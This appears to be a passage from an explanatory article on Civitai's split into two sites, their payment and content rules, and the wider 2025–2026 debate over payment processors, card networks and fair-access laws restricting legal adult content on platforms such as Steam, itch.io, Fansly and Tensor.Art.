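The two sites still share much of their content. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover image on each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. The files, reviews and download counts are the same on both, so a LoRA with a modest page on civitai.com may be the same file that civitai.red advertises with pornographic samples. The sites differ in what visitors see, what they can generate and which Buzz they spend.

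Some Buzz now crosses between the sites. Winners of Civitai's contests receive Green Buzz on civitai.com and can choose Green or Yellow on civitai.red. If they don't claim the prize within 30 days, Civitai pays it in Green.

Civitai.com almost certainly accepts cards. It uses Green Buzz, which Civitai created for card payments, and Civitai's notes for 23 October 2026 mention a fault that affected "card-paying members". Civitai.red appears to rely mainly on cryptocurrency. Sogni's *Civitai alternative* describes the mature side as "crypto-only as of the 2026 split", but Sogni runs a rival image generator that accepts cards for uncensored models, so it benefits from making payment on Civitai look difficult. Sogni also tells readers to check Civitai's site for current details. Still, Civitai repaired its crypto deposit page in September, which shows that it continued to depend on crypto payments,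 and nothing suggests that a card processor has agreed to serve civitai.red.

In August 2026, Civitai also began selling memberships for Buzz, so a user who earns enough Buzz from popular models can get the ordinary perks without a card or a crypto wallet. These memberships don't include the Creator Program, which still requires a membership bought with money.

On 25 September 2026, Civitai relaxed some of the rules on civitai.red. It dropped the ban on sexual content involving mind-altered states, one of the bans it had added 17 months earlier for payment processors. Drugs in sexual content and nonconsensual sex remained prohibited. It is unclear whether hypnosis is allowed, since a moderator may well decide that a hypnotized character cannot consent. Civitai also limited its ban on flatulence to sexual content and specified that the incest rule covers human and humanoid characters. The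 terms of civitai.com did not change that day.

If civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency, it has no card processor to satisfy, which would explain why Civitai could drop the rule there but not why it kept most of the others. The company may want some of them for its own reasons, or it may still hope to find a high-risk processor for the site. It may also have to meet the content policies of crypto payment services and hosting firms.

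Two weeks later, Civitai changed the terms of both sites to explicitly ban violence against minors, including violent scenes that only imply harm to a child. On civitai.com, this ban and one on sexual content involving minors "in any style" replaced a vaguer rule against "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations."

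## Should payment companies decide what legal content can be sold?

### Three similar disputes in 2025

Other sites changed their rules under the same kind of pressure. Tensor.Art, which also shares image models and runs a generator, took in many of the users and model creators who left Civitai in May 2025, and it had a tool for importing their models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reports that on 11 July Tensor.Art announced that within 72 hours it would "temporarily" restrict pornographic content and depictions of celebrities. Tensor.Art also disabled the import tool.

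Tensor.Art blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" but cited no specific rule. It said the controversy over real people on Civitai had reached it through the import tool. That is believable, because anyone who had complained about a model on Civitai could find the same one on Tensor.Art. The company promised to look for ways to restore what it had hidden but gave no date, and it is unclear how much it restored.

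Fansly, where creators sell subscriptions to their own pictures and videos, changed its terms of service instead of announcing a temporary restriction. The change effectively banned furries, who create and dress as humanlike animal characters. According to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*, Fansly said that payment processors had classified "some anthropomorphic content as simulated bestiality". The new terms also banned image generators and chatbots that respond to users' prompts, and content featuring alcohol, cannabis or other intoxicants. There is no sign that Fansly has withdrawn the new terms.

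The furry ban probably comes from Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which lists bestiality among its examples of patently offensive images. The rule doesn't mention costumes or cartoon animals, so someone between Mastercard and Fansly seems to have extended it. The ban on intoxicants resembles Civitai's April ban on "mind-altered states", and the two sites' processors may well have used similar lists.

The dispute over video games is better documented because several companies involved made public statements. 404 Media reported that on 11 July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, urged PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving gaming platforms that host "rape, incest and child sexual abuse-themed games". Four days later Steam, Valve's store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and removed some games. Developers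 on Steam must now meet the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

On 23 July itch.io, a smaller store for independent games, hid all its adult content from search and browsing. The campaign had started over *No Mercy*, a game itch.io had already banned in April. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that Valve approves every page on Steam and could pick out specific games, whereas anyone can publish on itch.io, which has over 2 million pages and could not trust its users' tags. Buyers kept access to games they owned, but itch.io permanently stopped supporting some pages. It conceded that a company of its size had little ability to "push back," and was waiting for final decisions from Stripe and PayPal.

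Itch.io began reindexing free adult games on 31 July. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported that paid ones would follow much more slowly. Itch.io also stopped taking payments for adult content through Stripe. Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content* reported that Stripe attributed the restriction to its banking partners and left open the possibility of supporting adult content later.

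### Who ordered the games removed

Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), stating that it had "not evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game platforms and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". Valve responded the same day, telling GamingOnLinux that Mastercard had refused to speak to Valve directly and had instead communicated with processors and their acquirers. Valve said it had told the processors that its policy was to sell games that are legal to distribute, but they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

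Both companies could be telling the literal truth. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* pointed out that Mastercard doesn't process payments, so it can leave an acquirer to apply the rule without looking at a game. If Mastercard only forwarded Collective Shout's complaint, an acquirer facing a $200,000 fine would have known to apply the rule. Mastercard's claim about lawful purchases is harder to accept. Its rule covers transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard thinks may damage its goodwill, and the second category would be unnecessary if every lawful purchase were acceptable.

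A campaign group made the original demand, a card network set the rule, and processors and banks enforced it, so each could blame another. Civitai's users also struggled to tell who was responsible, and they had less information because Civitai named neither a company nor a rule.

### Legal exposure and the Pornhub suit

Payment companies' best argument is that they may be liable for what they help to sell. The main test is Serena Fleites's 2021 lawsuit against Visa and MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub. Fleites said that when she was 14, her boyfriend coerced her into sending nude videos and uploaded them to Pornhub without her knowledge. She and 33 other plaintiffs allege that Visa knowingly profited from videos like these.

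In 2022 a federal court in California refused to dismiss Visa from the case, reasoning that one could infer that Visa "intended to help MindGeek monetize child porn", Vice reported. Visa's chief executive objected in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022) that a court at that stage must accept unproven allegations as true.

In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu dismissed every claim against Visa. According to *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a summary by the law firm Buchalter, the judge found that Visa had passively continued to provide an ordinary service, and that keeping a client after warning signs did not by itself amount to a conspiracy.

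The plaintiffs revised their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu let the case proceed under the federal trafficking law and California's unfair competition law. Accounts of the order appear to conflict. McGrady (2026), in *Court*, reported that the judge found the conspiracy allegation sufficient, while Payments Dive reported that he had permanently dismissed a civil conspiracy claim. McGrady was probably describing a claim under the trafficking law, and Payments Dive a separate one under state law.

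Later in July, Hsu also rejected Visa's request to penalize the plaintiffs' lawyers for allegations it called baseless. Visa and the plaintiffs had asked for an 8 September deadline for Visa's formal answer. Visa also faces 14 related cases, though no court has found it liable. In a separate class action, the companies behind Pornhub agreed to pay $120 million, and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval in November 2026, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

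This is a good reason for a payment company to act on evidence of real abuse, but not to refuse an incest-themed game, because the Pornhub claims depend on real victims and on what Visa knew about illegal videos. A payment company might still drop the game to save the cost of checking it, but that would be a commercial choice rather than a legal duty.

The suit may also give campaigners more influence. The plaintiffs say Visa learned of the problem partly from advocacy groups, so plaintiffs can later use a letter like Collective Shout's as evidence that a company knew. A cautious lawyer might advise dropping the merchant even if most of the letter concerned fiction that was legal.

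### The freedom to refuse a customer

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) argues that financial companies may generally choose their customers. They can't refuse someone because of race or religion, but the First Amendment does not bind them because they are neither public utilities nor part of the government. Regulators have also made them "gatekeepers" who must keep criminals out of the financial system, which requires the power to refuse customers.

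The usual reply is that the freedom to refuse business matters much more when there are few companies to choose from. If one bookshop refuses a magazine, another will stock it, but an online store that loses Visa or Mastercard loses a large share of its customers. The *Credit Card Competition Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Welch's office calls cards "a take-it-or-leave-it system" and the two networks a duopoly. Its criticism is about fees, but it applies equally well to content.

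The argument that merchants have nowhere else to go is stronger against a card network than against a single processor. PC Gamer noted that Verotel and CCBill take major cards for adult businesses, so Stripe's refusal does not by itself cut a merchant off from card payments. Yet Civitai spent the summer of 2025 looking for a specialist processor and still had none in October. Merchants may have little real choice, even among many processors, when every processor fears fines under the same network rules.

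### Acting before the law does

Payment companies can also act faster than a legislature, and Civitai is the best example in their favor. Models of real people had accumulated on the site for years, and no US law clearly prohibited distributing them, but Civitai removed them within days when its payments depended on doing so. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* distinguished Civitai's models from other content that payment companies had restricted, on the grounds that people had used the models to cause harm.

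But payment companies had also been slow and inconsistent. In early 2024 Stripe dropped Wishtender, a wishlist site popular with sex workers that didn't allow nudity or adult words. Stripe had just banned "fetish services", according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Yet it kept serving Civitai and Mage Space, two AI image sites whose users were making large amounts of pornography. If Stripe's priority had been preventing harm to real people, it would have dropped those two sites first.

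The pressure also works only on sites that need to take payments. After Civitai's models moved to Tensor.Art, which earned money from users, the pressure reached that site too. It had little effect on the copies that people re-uploaded to Hugging Face, where downloading is free.

### Unpublished demands and lost fiction

A merchant can hardly contest a demand if it doesn't know who made it or under which rule. Even Valve, one of the largest companies in gaming, could not get Mastercard to talk to it. Developers on itch.io could not tell at first which kinds of content were the problem, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content*.

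In the networks' defense, Mastercard publishes its rulebook, and precise lists have drawbacks. When itch.io added a list of prohibited themes to its policy, it admitted that people could argue over what many items meant, but it published the list because it thought creators were better off with more information. Mastercard's rule is less helpful because its examples end with "any other material" that Mastercard deems unacceptable, so a seller can read the rule and still not know whether a particular game is allowed.

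Mastercard requires adult sites to offer an appeal to anyone depicted in their content, but Valve's experience suggests that merchants have no similar appeal when Mastercard's rule is used against them. Cost is a weak reason for a network not to offer one when its interpretation of a rule affects thousands of sellers at once. For a single small account, though, processors might fairly object that a hearing would usually cost more than the account earns them.

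Critics also object that these demands cover legal fiction as well as material that harms real people. Itch.io hid every adult game under pressure. Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game, and it could not review 2 million pages in a few days. Mastercard could reply that it never told itch.io to hide every adult game, and that itch.io chose to. But hiding too much was the easiest safe response, and a payment company that makes a vague and urgent demand should expect it.

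### A deepfake and a drawing

Suppose a site sells a nonconsensual sexual deepfake of a real woman and a drawing of sex between a fictional adult brother and sister. Civitai's April 2025 rules banned content like the drawing, which payment companies often prohibit too.

The argument from legal exposure applies to the deepfake. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish one knowingly, and a processor that keeps serving the seller after a warning could reasonably fear a suit like Fleites's. The drawing has no victim who could bring such a suit, but a drawing of a child would carry legal risk because some countries criminalize it.

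Speed also matters for the deepfake, because every day it stays online can do more damage to the woman it shows. If she had consented, the seller can produce a signed release and have the image restored. Nobody is hurt if a payment company takes a month to hear an appeal about the drawing. The seller of the drawing has no such document to produce, because the objection is to the subject itself. An appeal would help only if the rule were specific enough for the seller to show that the drawing didn't break it.

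The two broadest arguments apply equally to all the images. Someone who relies only on the freedom to choose customers has to let payment companies refuse the drawing, as well as a gun shop or a political magazine. If the only objection is to the card networks' power, then they should have kept handling payments for Civitai's models of real people, where those were legal. Neither position is attractive, and it makes more sense to let payment companies act quickly against content that harms an identifiable person, but to expect them to give much better reasons and offer an appeal when the content harms no identifiable person.

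### Fair-access rules and bills

US politicians have mostly proposed a different remedy, which is a duty to serve lawful customers. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), against "politicized or unlawful debanking". The term includes refusing customers because of lawful business that a financial company "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The order gave bank regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk (the danger that a client will make a bank look bad) from their guidance. It also told them to find and penalize institutions that debank people unlawfully.

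The order remains in force but offers Civitai very little help. It works through agencies that supervise banks and credit unions, while the demands on Civitai came from payment processors. Civitai would also need to show a political motive, and a processor could cite its published ban on pornography or the card networks' fines as its reason instead. Even if Civitai showed such a motive, it could not sue under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

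Two of those agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), finalized a rule in April 2026. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the two agencies may no longer criticize a bank over reputation risk or push it to close accounts solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. The rule took effect on 9 June (Federal Register, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February.

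The OCC and FDIC rule on reputation risk gave banks no new duties. They may still turn a client away to protect their own reputation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The rule would help Civitai only if a regulator had been discouraging banks from serving it, and there is no evidence of that. Mastercard can still fine an acquirer for damage to Mastercard's brand, which is much like reputation risk written into a private contract.

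Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard on 26 March 2026 that they may break the law if they drop customers unfairly or contrary to their own terms. In the letter to Visa, FTC (2026), he condemned cutting off people who had "attracted the ire" of "overzealous activists", which sounds similar to Valve's complaint.

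However, Ferguson was mainly concerned with political and religious views, and his letters are warnings rather than rulings. Civitai would have a weak case against a processor whose terms already ban pornography. The letters also cite the FTC's past actions against payment companies for facilitating fraud, including one from June 2025 against Paddle, which Civitai had announced as its provider in August 2024. A processor can therefore get into trouble with the FTC for serving fraudulent merchants as well as for dropping merchants improperly.

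The *Fair Access to Banking Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than any of these. A bank with at least $10 billion in assets would normally have to judge each customer by financial standards it had set in advance, and it could not refuse someone at the request of others. It would have to give any rejected customer a written explanation, and reputation could not be the only reason. Customers could sue for triple damages.

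The bill would also forbid card networks from restricting lawful customers over "political or reputational risk considerations", whether directly or through a processor. This provision is the most relevant to Civitai and would seriously weaken Mastercard's brand-damage rule. But the penalty would be at most $10,000 per violation, a twentieth of what Mastercard may charge an acquirer over one merchant.

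The Fair Access to Banking Act might not protect Civitai. A processor that isn't a bank could still refuse the company unless the processor was acting for a network, and a bank could refuse it by citing chargebacks. The bill also protects only people who comply with the law, and Civitai's opponents would point to illegal images its users had made. The bill was still in committee in both chambers in mid-2026, and LegiScan's *Fair Access to Banking Act* (2025) lists 96 sponsors in the House, all Republicans.

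Another bill, the Credit Card Competition Act, would require cards from major banks to work on at least two networks. It had not passed by October 2026, when President Trump was again urging Congress to pass it, according to PYMNTS's *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act* (2026). More competition might lower fees, but it would help Civitai only if another network had looser content rules and an acquirer was willing to use it.

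### Published rules, appeals and laws on content

A narrower remedy would let payment companies refuse content but require them to give reasons. A company making a demand would have to identify itself, cite the rule and give the merchant time to respond. The card network would hear appeals about the meaning of its rule. An exception for urgent cases could let a processor block a suspected deepfake before hearing from the seller.

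The Fair Access to Banking Act's requirement for a written explanation comes closest to this, but it would bind only large banks. None of the measures in force by late 2026 gives merchants a right to appeal to a card network. Such a right might not have saved Civitai's card payments, because Stripe's published terms clearly excluded pornography. But Civitai's users would have learned who had demanded the April bans, and whether a card network was actually concerned about diaper and hypnosis content.

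Legislatures could instead regulate the harmful content itself. The Take It Down Act already does this for published sexual deepfakes. It applies to Civitai whether or not the site takes cards, and to sites that charge nothing. But the Act doesn't mention the models people use to make deepfakes, so payment companies are still enforcing a ban on those models that Congress has not passed. A law against distributing models made for sexual deepfakes would cover them without restricting drawings. Congress would have to define such models carefully, because a LoRA trained on images of an actress has innocent uses too.
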